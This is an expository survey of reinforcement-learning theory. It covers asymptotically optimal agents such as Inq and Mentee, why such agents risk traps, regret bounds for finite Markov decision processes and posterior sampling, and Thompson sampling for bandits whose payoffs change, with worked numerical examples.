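Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic policy's value converges to the optimum with probability 1 in every computable environment. In 2016 it was unknown whether a randomised policy could do this. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, constructed one for agents with a bounded horizon, such as those with a fixed discount per step. They call it Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner.

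Inq usually follows the Bayes-optimal policy. For each length m, it also finds the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain, measured by how much the results would change its posterior. At each step, it takes the next action of such a plan with a probability proportional to that expected gain, capped at 1/(m²(m + 1)). The same rule applies to plans that began up to m − 1 steps ago. Inq therefore completes a five-step plan only if it randomly chooses to explore five times in a row.

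The prior has finite entropy, so Inq can expect to gain only a finite amount of information over its lifetime. If the expected gain from some m-step plans kept exceeding a fixed amount, Inq would complete infinitely many of them and gain an infinite amount. The expected gain must therefore go to zero, and the probability of exploring goes to zero with it. Once Inq would learn almost nothing from even the most informative m-step plan, it can predict the results of every such plan almost correctly and so pick a nearly optimal one.

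Inq avoids the problem in the example with α and β because it never commits to finishing a plan. Even in the middle of a test, it will probably return to the policy that seems best, so its value stays close to the optimum.

The proof covers each fixed number of steps ahead, but a growing horizon might grow faster than the agent learns. Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that no agent with an unbounded horizon can converge with probability 1 in all computable environments. Their result is therefore hard to combine with the regret theorem, which needs a growing horizon to cover ordinary weakly communicating processes. Their agent is also incomputable, as any agent with this guarantee for all computable environments must be.

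Cohen and colleagues tested approximate versions of the agents on grids where one square dispensed a reward of 1 three times out of four, and averaged the results over 50 runs. Inq and Thompson sampling did about equally well on a 10 × 10 grid, but Inq did better on a 20 × 20 grid. The agents planned only six steps ahead, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that the Thompson-sampling agent moved at random whenever it drew an environment in which the dispenser was more than six steps away.

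### What an asymptotically optimal agent has to try

An agent whose value converges with probability 1 can still fall into a trap. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, under one assumption, such an agent will end up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself.

Their theorem concerns an agent whose value converges to the optimum with probability 1 in every environment with a computable probability distribution. It assumes that the agent's value in the true environment eventually stays below some fixed number less than 1, the maximum. They call this assumption No Heaven. Under it, the agent cannot receive near-maximal rewards forever, but it can receive a maximal reward now and then, even infinitely often. The theorem states that, under this assumption, for any event E, the probability is 1 that E either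 happens or becomes inaccessible.

An event is accessible infinitely often if some kind of situation that a program can recognise from the history recurs infinitely often, and following some computable deterministic policy for k steps from that situation brings about the event with probability at least ε, for a fixed k and a fixed ε > 0. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible. By a second theorem, if the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal, the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, which means that no situation offering such a chance of the event continues to take up a positive share of the agent's time.

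The proof first shows that the agent must try every computable policy infinitely often from every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose instead that it follows one such policy for m steps from one such situation only n times. Some other computable environment is identical to the true one until trial n + 1, after which every reward is 1. The agent cannot distinguish the two from what it has seen, so it behaves the same way in both and never makes the extra trial. But in the other environment, that trial would have given it a value of 1, and by the No Heaven assumption it gets less. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the premise.

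If one of the things the agent tries has at least a 1% chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving 459 separate trials is below 1%, and there are infinitely many trials. The agent survives only if it stops having opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because a person or an autopilot that could no longer do anything to destroy itself would have lost much of its normal capacity, though they accept that the word does not suit a chess program. The theorem applies equally to harmless events, because an agent that tries everything will also bring about any good outcome that stays accessible.

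The second theorem covers Thompson sampling less clearly than Cohen and colleagues suggest. They call the Thompson-sampling agent weakly asymptotically optimal and cite the 2016 paper, which leaves open whether it is. But they also state that the agent tries everything in the sense of their proof, whether or not the No Heaven assumption holds. The reason is roughly that an environment that gives rewards of 1 after one more trial makes the same predictions as the true environment until that trial, so its odds against the true environment don't change before then. The agent therefore keeps drawing that environment, and makes the trial if the opportunity comes up while the agent is following that draw.

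The result depends on which environments the agent considers possible. An agent can be asymptotically optimal in its class without jumping off a cliff if the class contains no environment in which jumping leads to lasting bliss. Ergodicity also removes the danger, because an agent that can always return to where it was cannot be destroyed. Cohen and colleagues object that algorithms designed for ergodic environments may fail catastrophically in real ones, whereas algorithms that assume noise is normally distributed often fail only slightly when it isn't.

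They consider it reasonable for a Bayes-optimal agent to stop exploring. In their example, one action always pays ½. The other pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 after that, but the agent assigns probability ½ to it never paying. With a discount of 0.9 per step, trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever pay falls to 1/103. Another trial then has an expected value of at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries it again. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to keep trying it.

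As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, an agent that explores only by handing control to a mentor. Like Inq, it explores more when it expects to learn more. If its horizon is bounded, the probability that it hands over control goes to zero, and its value eventually matches or exceeds that of the mentor's policy.

They compared Mentee with Inq, Thompson sampling and BayesExp, which explores in bursts to gain information, on a 10 × 10 grid with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and moved at random except to avoid them. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the mentor and the other three agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Only its exploration is safe, since it could still walk into a trap while following the policy it believes is best.

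## Regret bounds in finite Markov decision processes

The 2016 theorem of Leike and colleagues covers a very large class of environments but gives no rate of learning. For Markov decision processes with finitely many states, several researchers have proved regret bounds with explicit rates. Most of these bounds contain a factor that measures recoverability as the time or reward the agent loses in getting back from a bad state.

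The bounds assume that the agent can see which state it is in and that the transition probabilities and average rewards never change. They therefore don't cover the A/B chain, in which the agent could not see its progress.

### Four classes of process

Ergodic processes are the most restricted class, because every policy must eventually take the agent from any state to any other. Leike calls a process "weakly communicating" if, for any two states, some policy takes the agent from the first to the second. Most work on regret bounds calls such a process "communicating" and uses "weakly communicating" more broadly. Under the definition in *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes* (Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues, 2017), a weakly communicating process may also have states that the agent leaves for good under every policy, as long as the remaining states communicate. A general process need not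 meet any of these conditions.

The diameter D measures how hard it is to get around. For each pair of states, take the policy that makes the trip fastest on average. D is the longest of these average times:

D = max over s ≠ s′ of min over π of E[time to reach s′ from s under π].

| Class | Example | D |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | X ⇄ Y. The action "move" changes the state with probability 0.9, and "stay" changes it with probability 0.1. | 1.1 |
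| Communicating | X ⇄ Y. "Move" changes the state with probability 0.9, and "stay" never does. | 1.1 |
| Weakly communicating | Z → X ⇄ Y. Every action leads from Z to X, and no action leads back to Z. | Infinite |
| General | X ← Z → Y. The agent goes from Z to X or Y and can never leave. | Infinite |

The bottom two examples both have an infinite diameter, but only the last one can contain a trap. In the weakly communicating example, no policy can keep the agent in Z, so leaving it isn't a mistake. The best policy for a weakly communicating process earns the same long-run average reward from every starting state. In the last example, the two doors again, the average depends on the agent's choice at Z.

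### How a longer trip raises the regret

Jaksch and colleagues proved in 2010 that for any algorithm, there is a communicating process with S states, A actions and diameter D in which its expected regret over T steps is at least a constant times √(DSAT).

A process with two states illustrates where D comes from. The agent earns 1 per step in the rewarding state and nothing in the empty state. Whatever it does in the rewarding state, it drops into the empty one with probability 1/10,000 per step. In the empty state, one action takes it back with probability 1/10,000 per step and the other with a probability 25% higher. The diameter D is therefore 10,000 steps.

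In a million steps, the agent spends about half its time in the empty state and escapes about 50 times. If it divides its attempts equally between the two actions, it sees about 25 escapes with each, give or take 5, so it can't reliably tell which action is better. Always using the better action would earn 0.556 per step, while dividing the attempts equally earns 0.529, a loss of about 26,000 in reward over the run.

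If the agent instead crosses between the states a hundred times as often, D is 100. The agent then sees thousands of escapes and would notice a 25% difference early in the run. Only a difference of about 2.5% would go undetected, and the resulting loss would be about 3,100. A diameter 100 times as long therefore makes the undetectable loss about eight times as large, close to the factor of ten expected from the square root.

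Without its constant, the formula gives a regret of 200,000 for two states, two actions, a million steps and D = 10,000. For D = 1,000,000 it gives two million, but regret can't exceed the total reward available, which is less than that. The formula therefore makes sense only if T is at least DSA, which here is four million steps. In a shorter run, an agent in the empty state may never get back. If its chance of leaving is one in a million per step, an agent that starts there has a 37% chance of still being there after a million steps, so the process behaves much like one with a trap during that run, even though it is communicating.

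The diameter can also overstate how much an agent loses by being in a bad state. If both states gave the same reward, the agent would lose nothing by being in either, however long it took to move between them. Many bounds therefore use the span, which is the difference in total reward between starting in the best state and starting in the worst under the optimal policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, the span is never larger than the diameter. In the two-state process with both crossing probabilities at 1/10,000, the span is 5,000, because an agent that starts in the empty state stays there for 10,000 steps on average and receives half a unit less reward per step than the long-run average.

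*The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, a 2025 paper, continues the work on lower limits for this class.

### Episodes with resets

Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved a regret bound for Strens's method of keeping one draw for a whole episode. Each episode lasts τ steps and begins in a state drawn from the same starting distribution. The agent's expected regret over T steps is of order

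τS√(AT log(SAT)).

The proof depends on the fact that, given the history so far, the true process and the one the agent draws have the same distribution, namely the agent's posterior. Averaged over the prior, the best attainable value is therefore the same in both processes. So in calculating expected regret, Osband and colleagues can replace the value of the unknown optimal policy with the value that the agent's own policy would have in the process it drew. Expected regret then becomes the expected difference between what the agent's policy would earn in the drawn process and what it earns in the true one. Because the agent actually follows this policy, its observations are directly relevant to both quantities.

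This difference shrinks as the agent gathers data. After the agent has taken an action N times in a given state, its error in predicting the next state is of order √(S/N). The sum of 1/√N over all visits to the SA state-action pairs is at most about 2√(SAT). An error about the next state can lose the agent at most the τ rewards of an episode. Multiplying √S, √(SAT) and τ gives the bound, apart from the logarithm.

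If we take the unknown constant as 1, then with ten states, two actions and episodes of ten steps, the formula gives an average loss of 0.58 per step over a million steps and 0.065 over a hundred million. The first figure is too large to be much use, but the bound shows how fast the loss must eventually fall.

The bound holds for any prior, but it averages regret over that prior. An agent could do much worse in a process it considered unlikely. Since the expected regret of an episode is never negative, a process with prior probability w can have at most 1/w times the average regret. For a process with a prior probability of 1%, the bound is 100 times as large but still grows as √T, up to a logarithmic factor. Osband and colleagues prove a corresponding result for every process with positive prior probability. With a continuous prior, each process usually has probability zero, so the argument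 gives no bound for it.

The theorem doesn't require the process to be communicating. The process can contain traps, because the reset takes the agent out of them. The episode length τ limits how much reward can be lost to one mistake, as the diameter or the span does in a process without resets. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018) point out in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* that in tasks of fixed length, an algorithm explores only the states it can reach before the end, so unreachable states don't harm its performance.

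### One unbroken run

Without resets, the agent has to decide when to draw again. Ouyang and colleagues end an interval when it becomes one step longer than the previous one, or when the agent has more than doubled its number of visits to some state-action pair since the interval began. The agent thus draws again early if it has learned a lot about one of these pairs, and otherwise lets the intervals lengthen slowly.

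They assume that every process to which the prior gives weight is weakly communicating and has a span of at most H. Averaged over the prior, the regret is then at most

(H + 1)√(2SAT log T) + 49HS√(AT log(AT)).

The expression follows from splitting regret into three parts. The first arises because the length of an interval depends on what happens during it, which breaks the exact symmetry between the drawn process and the true one. Because an interval can be at most one step longer than the last, this part is no larger than the number of intervals. The second part comes from switching policies. A new policy starts from whatever state the old one left the agent in, which can increase regret by as much as H each time. The third part comes from the agent's error about the transition probabilities, which shrinks with experience as before.

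Ouyang and colleagues show that there are at most √(2SAT log T) intervals. With two states and two actions, the limit is about 10,500 intervals in a million steps, or one every 95 steps. An agent that resampled at every step would have a million intervals, and the same argument would only limit its loss to H on each. This is consistent with the failure of constant resampling in the A/B chain, though an upper bound alone can't show that an agent fails.

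For H = 1, the bound on the average loss per step is 0.55 over a million steps and 0.007 over ten billion. For H = 5,000, as in the two-state process with slow crossings, the bound stays above 1 until the run reaches about 15 trillion steps. Before then it guarantees nothing, because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the average loss cannot exceed 1 anyway. Ouyang and colleagues report that their algorithm did better in simulations than other algorithms with comparable guarantees, so its actual losses may be far smaller than the bound.

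The algorithm also works with approximate planning. If the error in the kth policy is at most 1/(k + 1) per step, the extra regret is at most √(2SAT log T), so the agent can plan roughly at first and more carefully later.

Fruit and colleagues object to the assumption about H. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their algorithm doesn't take H as an input, but their theorem does require a finite H that bounds the span of every process in the prior. Suppose the agent knows that the two crossing probabilities in the two-state process are equal, and has a uniform prior between 0 and 1 over their shared value, p. The span is then 1/(2p). It exceeds 5,000 with a prior probability of only 1 in 10,000, but it has no upper limit, so no finite H works for the whole prior. Fruit and colleagues argue that the same happens with most continuous priors, including those chosen to express ignorance.

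The objection concerns the proof, so the agent may still learn well with such a prior. To satisfy the assumption, the prior would have to rule out very small crossing probabilities. For example, excluding values below 0.001 gives H = 500. Restricting the prior this way means assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes within a known time.

Leike and colleagues require recoverability only in the true environment, whereas Ouyang and colleagues require every process in the prior to have a limited span. This stricter requirement lets Ouyang and colleagues calculate how fast the average regret falls.

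Regret bounds for unbroken runs have been hard to prove correctly. Ouyang and colleagues developed their bound after Osband and Van Roy found a mistake in Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári's earlier proof for posterior sampling. Fruit and colleagues report a major flaw in the proof for one version of REGAL, a method that uses the span but doesn't sample from a posterior.

### When one parameter governs the process

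In many practical problems, a few unknown numbers determine the whole process. A shop may know everything about its costs and deliveries but not the average demand. It can then learn something from each day's sales about what would happen at every stock level, including levels it has never tried.

Kim's 2017 theorem covers ergodic processes with finitely many possible parameter values and assumes that every action gives some information about the parameter. The expected probability of drawing a wrong value at step t is then at most a·e^(−bt), where a and b are positive constants that depend on the true value. Summing over all steps gives an expected total of at most a/(1 − e^(−b)) wrong draws, or about 100 if a = 1 and b = 0.01. Each wrong draw adds a limited amount of regret in an ergodic process, so total expected regret stays below a constant. This result holds for each possible parameter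 value, not only on average over the prior.

Such an agent hardly needs to explore, since it learns from every action. The assumption excludes the earlier two-lever problem with payoff probabilities (0.6, 0.5) and the rival (0.6, 0.9), because pulling the left lever gives no evidence about which is true. Gimelfarb and Kim (2023), in *Thompson Sampling for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes with Uninformative Actions*, replace it with conditions that allow some actions to reveal nothing. They obtain an expected regret bound of order 1/T. This makes sense as an average per step, which corresponds to bounded total regret. They say their conditions are easy to check in many queueing, stock control and pricing problems. They still need some stability in how the process moves. Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal (2024), in *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes*,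 report that Gimelfarb and Kim assume the process is ergodic under the optimal policy.

Gopalan and Mannor, in *Thompson Sampling for Learning Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (2014), use a state to which the agent keeps returning. Their agent draws a new parameter at each return, so an episode lasts from one visit to the next. Their regret bound depends on how long the optimal policy takes to return to this state. The shop could start its episodes on days when its shelves are empty, provided such days keep occurring whatever it orders.

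### States the agent cannot reach

Someone who describes a task to an agent often includes states that can never occur. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car with a weak engine must build up speed by rolling back and forth in a valley. The usual description allows every combination of position and velocity within certain limits. But the car can't be moving right at the far left edge, because it would have had to come from beyond the edge. Fruit and colleagues give another example from the video game Breakout, where a wall with a hole only in its middle is a valid image but can't arise in a game that starts with an intact wall.

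Such states make the diameter infinite. They cause particular trouble for optimistic algorithms, which act as if the environment were the best process consistent with the evidence. An optimistic agent that has never seen a state assumes the state gives the maximum reward and keeps trying to reach it. If the state is unreachable, the agent never discovers its mistake, and its regret can grow linearly.

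Fruit and colleagues propose an optimistic algorithm, TUCRL, that temporarily ignores such states. At step t, if the agent has tried an action in some state more than about √(t/(SA)) times without reaching a given unvisited state, it treats that transition as impossible. With 100 states and four actions, the threshold is 50 tries at step 1,000,000, so the agent rules out an action it has tried 60 times as a way to reach new states. If it doesn't try the action again, the threshold reaches 60 at about step 1,440,000, and the agent again considers the action a possible way to reach them. The agent therefore doesn't permanently dismiss rare transitions.

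The regret of TUCRL is of order D′√(Γ′S′AT), up to logarithmic factors, and unreachable states no longer affect this rate. Here D′ is the diameter of the part of the process in which the agent can move around, S′ is the number of states in that part, and Γ′ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action there.

The TUCRL abstract describes the algorithm as efficient in "any finite Markov Decision Process", but the theorem applies only if the agent can get back to its starting state from every state it can reach. The two doors violate this condition because the agent can't return after choosing. TUCRL therefore handles unreachable states but doesn't protect the agent from states it can't leave.

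Unreachable states also limit how fast any algorithm can learn. In a communicating process, TUCRL's regret eventually grows only logarithmically. Fruit and colleagues prove that in weakly communicating processes, any algorithm that achieves logarithmic growth must first incur linear regret for a number of steps exponential in the size of the problem. No matter how long an agent has tried and failed to reach a state, it can't be certain whether the state is unreachable or only very hard to reach.

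The following table leaves out constants and logarithms:

| Result | What makes mistakes recoverable | Total regret | Holds for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues | A reset every τ steps | τS√(AT) | The average over the prior |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Every process in the prior is weakly communicating with span at most H | HS√(AT) | The average over the prior |
| Kim | The process is ergodic | Bounded, if every action is informative | Each parameter value |
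| Fruit and colleagues (optimistic) | The agent can always return to its starting state | D′√(Γ′S′AT) | Each process |

### Regret that an agent can still avoid

Adelman and colleagues argue that ordinary regret can hide the fact that an agent has learned. In one of their examples, the agent first chooses between two rooms, A and B, and can never leave the room it enters. If the true parameter is B, room B gives a reward of 1 per step, while room A offers one action that gives 0 and another that gives 0.5. An agent that is almost sure the parameter is A enters room A. After the first reward, it learns that it was wrong, and from the next step on it always takes the action that gives 0.5. This is the best action available in room A, but the agent's regret still grows by 0.5 per step forever.

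They divide regret, as seen from step n, into three parts. One is the reward the agent has already lost. Another, which they call state regret, is the future reward that it must lose because of the state it is now in. The last is residual regret, the future reward that it will lose by continuing with Thompson sampling when it could switch to the optimal policy:

residual regret at step n = E[V*(Xₙ)] − V(n).

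Here Xₙ is the state the agent has reached, V* is the highest value attainable from that state, and V(n) is the expected value of continuing as before. Values are discounted by a constant factor β per step.

Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.9 to parameter A, and β is 0.9. Living in room B is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and living in room A is worth at most 5. Since the agent enters the wrong room with probability 0.9, its average state regret is 4.5. Its residual regret is zero from the second step after the choice.

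In a revised version of the paper, Adelman and colleagues trace residual regret to a similar measure that Zhou and colleagues used in 2021. They also show that expected residual regret goes to zero exactly when an agent satisfies a criterion from control theory that Schäl introduced in 1987. For a constant discount, this criterion is asymptotic optimality in mean, the property that Leike and colleagues proved for Thompson sampling in 2016.

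So an agent that has ruined its prospects can have zero residual regret. Adelman and colleagues defend this by pointing out that, at step n, only residual regret depends on what the agent does next. This is a good reason for the agent to ignore past losses and state regret at that point. But someone choosing an algorithm before the first step can still avoid state regret by choosing one that is less likely to enter the wrong room.

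Their main theorem is that expected residual regret falls exponentially fast. If average rewards are at most M in size, it is at most

2M(1 + β)a·e^(−bn)/(1 − β)²,

where a and b are positive constants like those in Kim's theorem. The states and actions can be continuous, but there must be finitely many possible parameter values, and every action must help to tell them apart. In one of their simulations, the agent chose between two actions with average rewards of 0.3 and 0.8, while the wrong parameter value predicted 0.5 and 0.4. Averaged over 100 runs, it had learned the right value after about 40 steps.

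The theorem also requires that, whatever the agent does, any state can follow any other in a single step with a probability density above some positive minimum. In a process with finitely many states, this would mean that every transition has at least some positive probability c, so the diameter would be at most 1/c. The two rooms violate this condition. Adelman and colleagues define residual regret in a way that makes sense when there are traps, but their bound therefore applies only when there are none. The 2016 theorem of Leike and colleagues allows traps but gives no rate.

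Adelman and colleagues also show that the posterior probability of the true parameter goes to 1 with probability 1. Their proof assumes that the posterior probability converges to some limit, which follows from the martingale argument given earlier.

### Larger state spaces and language-model agents

Recent work on posterior sampling has mainly extended the bounds to processes with too many states to list. Adelman and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Li and Luo on processes that are mixtures of known components, and a 2026 paper by Bayrooti and colleagues on continuous states and actions with Gaussian models. Both papers relax the assumption that the agent can visit every state many times, but they still treat tasks of a fixed length, so the effects of a mistake end with the episode.

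*Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (2025) combines posterior sampling with Q-learning, so the agent can act without first sampling a complete Markov decision process and solving it.

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, apply posterior sampling to agents built on language models. Such an agent can express a hypothesis about its task in words, whereas earlier agents needed a table of transition probabilities. The method can therefore be used on tasks that have no explicit list of states.

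The bound of Osband and colleagues applies to an agent of this kind only under the same conditions. A guessing game that resets after each round satisfies the reset condition, because a poor guess in one round does not put the agent in a worse position in the next. A task in which the agent can delete a file it needs fails this condition unless someone restores the file between attempts.

The proof also requires the agent to draw hypotheses with their correct posterior probabilities. If the true hypothesis has a posterior probability of 5%, a Thompson-sampling agent takes 20 episodes on average to try it, even if it learns nothing in the meantime. A language model that proposes the same hypothesis once in a thousand attempts would take 1,000 episodes on average, and one that never proposes it might never find the best policy. Resets can't correct this, because they undo the effects of the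 agent's actions but don't change how it chooses hypotheses.

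## Bandits whose payoffs change

The regret bounds for Markov decision processes assume that transition probabilities and average rewards never change, and much of the difficulty in these problems is recovering from bad states. In a bandit with changing payoffs, no pull affects what later pulls can earn, so the agent can correct a mistake at its next step, but the payoffs may have changed by then. Such bandits test the other half of Ortega and Braun's claim, that an agent can learn only if its environment is stable over time.

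### An agent that believes payoffs are fixed

Suppose a lever pays with probability 0.7 for 1,000 pulls and with probability 0.3 from then on. An agent that believes the probability is fixed averages over all its data. After n further pulls its estimate is about

(700 + 0.3n)/(1,000 + n),

which takes another 1,000 pulls to fall to 0.5. If the agent could have pulled a second lever that it knows pays half the time, it loses about 200 payoffs during the delay.

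The agent's posterior does not reveal this problem. After 500 pulls at the new rate, the estimate is 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.013, so the true value of 0.3 is about 20 standard deviations away. The delay also grows with the agent's experience. If the lever had paid well for 100,000 pulls, the agent would need another 100,000 to respond to the change. A single change halfway through a run therefore lowers the average payoff by about 0.1 per step, however long the run is, so regret grows linearly with the run's length.

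The convergence proofs for Thompson sampling don't apply here, because they require the true environment to have positive prior probability. This agent's prior includes only environments in which each lever's payoff distribution never changes.

The simplest remedy is to give old data less weight. If each result counts 0.99 times as much as the one after it, the estimate n pulls after the change is about 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 0.5 after 69 pulls. The loss drops from 200 payoffs to about 14 and no longer depends on how long the lever paid well before the change.

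### The price of forgetting

The weights 1, 0.99, 0.99² and so on add up to 100, so the agent never has more evidence about a lever than 100 pulls would give it. For a payoff probability near ½, the standard deviation of its posterior therefore never falls below about √(0.25/100) = 0.05.

Suppose the unknown lever's payoff probability stays at 0.6. The discounting agent's draws for that lever still sometimes fall below 0.5, and the agent then pulls the worse lever. By a rough calculation, this happens on about 5% of steps, so the agent loses about 5,000 payoffs in every million steps. An agent that kept all its data would lose only a limited amount in total. The discounting agent's regret grows linearly even in a constant environment, because the agent can't rule out a recent change.

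A longer memory lets the agent retest inferior levers less often but slows its response to real changes. Suppose that payoffs change B times in T steps and that the agent remembers about m steps. It needs on the order of m steps to adapt to each change, so the changes cause a loss of about Bm. Between changes, its data about the inferior levers keep fading, so it has to test each of them about once every m steps, which adds a loss of about T/m. The total loss, Bm + T/m, is smallest when m = √(T/B), where it equals 2√(TB). For ten changes in a million steps, the best memory is about 316 steps.

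Qi, Wang and Zhu (2023), in *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved a regret bound of order √(TB) for a discounted Thompson-sampling agent that models payoffs with normal distributions. Earlier work had tested such agents only in experiments. If B stays fixed while T grows, regret of this order is sublinear, but by the calculation above the agent's memory must then grow with T. Choosing the discount requires some idea of how often the payoffs will change.

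### Windows and change points

A sliding window discards old rewards more abruptly than discounting does. In *Sliding-Window Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Settings* (2024), the agent uses only the most recent τ steps. If it pulled a lever N times in that window and earned S in total, it draws a value from a normal distribution with mean S/N and variance proportional to 1/N, then pulls the lever with the highest draw. With a window of 100 pulls, the estimate for the lever whose rate drops from 0.7 to 0.3 reaches 0.5 after 50 pulls. After 100 pulls, the old rate no longer affects the estimate, while the discounting agent's estimate is still 0.45.

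Both methods discard old data whether or not anything has changed. A Bayesian can instead give prior probability to changes and let the data show when one has happened. Mellor and Shapiro (2013), in *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection*, assume that at each step there is a small probability γ that every lever gets a new payoff probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Their agent keeps a posterior over the run length, which is the number of steps since the last change. At each step it

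1. draws a run length from this posterior;
2. draws a payoff probability for each lever from a Beta distribution that counts only the results since the supposed change;
3. pulls the lever with the highest draw and observes the result;
4. multiplies the probability of each run length by the probability it gave to that result;
5. moves a share γ of the total to run length zero, and lengthens every other run by one step.

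For the lever that drops from 0.7 to 0.3, let γ be 1/1,000. After 25 pulls at the new rate, the agent has typically seen seven or eight payouts. Such a sequence is roughly 1,000 times as probable under a newly drawn rate as under the old rate of 0.7. This offsets the prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against a change at that step, so the agent now assigns a change a probability of about one half.

| What the agent does with old data | Pulls until its estimate falls from 0.7 to 0.5 | Precision on a lever that never changes |
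|---|---|---|
| Keeps all of it | 1,000 | Improves without limit |
| Discounts it by 0.99 per pull | 69 | Standard deviation stays near 0.05 |
| Keeps the last 100 pulls | 50 | Standard deviation stays near 0.05 |
| Infers change points, with γ = 1/1,000 | About 25 | Improves, apart from a small chance of a recent change |

The small chance in the last row still keeps the agent exploring. In a second version of the method, each lever changes independently. If the agent leaves a lever alone for 693 steps, it estimates a 50% chance that the lever has changed and may try it again.

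Exact inference slows over time because every step adds another possible run length. Mellor and Shapiro keep a fixed number of run lengths by randomly discarding improbable ones without introducing bias. Their agent can also learn γ. If it supposes that *a* changes have occurred in *t* steps, it estimates the probability of another as (*a* + 1)/(*t* + 2), which is Laplace's rule applied to changes.

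They tested the method in six environments, four artificial and two built from real records of clicks on Yahoo! news stories and of exchange rates. On the real data, change-point Thompson sampling did better than the other bandit algorithms they tried. In a simulation where two levers always changed together, the inferred run lengths followed the actual changes, and were more accurate when the agent assumed a shared change point, because pulling either lever then gave evidence about it.

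An agent can also be made to wait for evidence before it adapts. The agent in *When May a Bandit Leave Its Anchor?* (2026) departs from its default behaviour only when an e-process is large enough. An e-process is a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis, and by Ville's inequality it is unlikely ever to grow large if the hypothesis is true. The experiment simulated 16,380 groups of bandits with nine patterns of change. Mean regret was 0.0390 for this agent and 0.0540 for a comparison agent that could adapt without meeting the evidence requirement. In 1,820 groups whose payoffs never changed, the figures were 0.0116 and 0.0294. In these simulations, the requirement therefore avoided most of the regret that adaptability added when payoffs were fixed, and it also reduced regret when payoffs changed.

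### How much change an agent can follow

A bound that counts changes treats a shift of 0.001 in the same way as a shift of 0.4. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, measure the size of the changes instead. At each step they take the largest change in any lever's average payoff, and they add these up over the run:

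V = Σ maxₖ |μₖ(t + 1) − μₖ(t)|,

where μₖ(t) is the average payoff of lever k at step t. The lever that drops from 0.7 to 0.3 contributes 0.4, whether it drops all at once or over a thousand steps. Regret here is the agent's shortfall against an oracle that always pulls whichever lever is best at that step.

Besbes and colleagues proved that for K levers and any V between 1/K and T/K, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least a constant times

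(KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

An example with a million steps, split into 100 batches of 10,000, shows where the exponents come from. In each batch, one of two levers pays with probability 0.51 and the other with probability 0.50, and a fresh coin toss decides which is which. An agent needs on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 pulls to tell the levers apart, which is the entire batch. It therefore loses on the order of 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 payoffs per batch. What it learns in one batch doesn't help in the next, so the losses add up to on the order of 10,000 payoffs over the run. The payoffs move by at most 0.01 between batches, so V is at most 1, and with V = 1, V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) is also 10,000. With fixed payoffs, worst-case regret is of order √T, or 1,000.

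Besbes and colleagues also give a policy, Rexp3, that achieves this rate up to a factor logarithmic in K. It uses Exp3, an algorithm designed for payoffs that an adversary chooses. Exp3 keeps a weight for each lever, raises that weight when the lever pays out (by more if it was unlikely to pull that lever), and makes a small share of its pulls at random. Rexp3 restarts Exp3 with equal weights at fixed intervals of about (K log K)^(1/3) · (T/V)^(2/3) steps, discarding everything it has learned.

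Rexp3 was simulated on two levers whose payoff probabilities rose and fell in opposite phase. Runs lasted between 3,000 and 40,000 steps, with 20,000 repetitions at each length. In theory, worst-case regret grows as T^((2+β)/3) when V = 3·T^β.

| β | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Besbes and colleagues think these results support their formula. The measured exponents rise with β as predicted, but they are all somewhat higher than the formula predicts, perhaps because the runs were too short to show the limiting rate. In the last row, V also exceeds T/2, the largest value the theorem covers for two levers.

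Rexp3 does not use Thompson sampling, but its way of forgetting is not the only one that works. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, studied upper-confidence-bound policies, which pull the lever with the highest plausible payoff. They showed that periodic restarts, a sliding window and discounting each achieve the best possible order of worst-case regret for a given V.

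Dividing the bound by T gives an average loss per step of order (KV/T)^(1/3). Apart from the factor for the number of levers, this is the cube root of the average change per step. If V grows in proportion to T, the average loss need not go to zero under any policy. If V grows more slowly, the loss can go to zero even if the payoffs never settle. For example, if V = √T, and ignoring constants and K, the loss is 0.1 per step over a million steps and 0.01 over a trillion, while the total change grows from 1,000 to a million. So for an agent that knows nothing about how the payoffs will move, they are "temporally stable" enough if their average change per step shrinks toward zero, even if they never converge.

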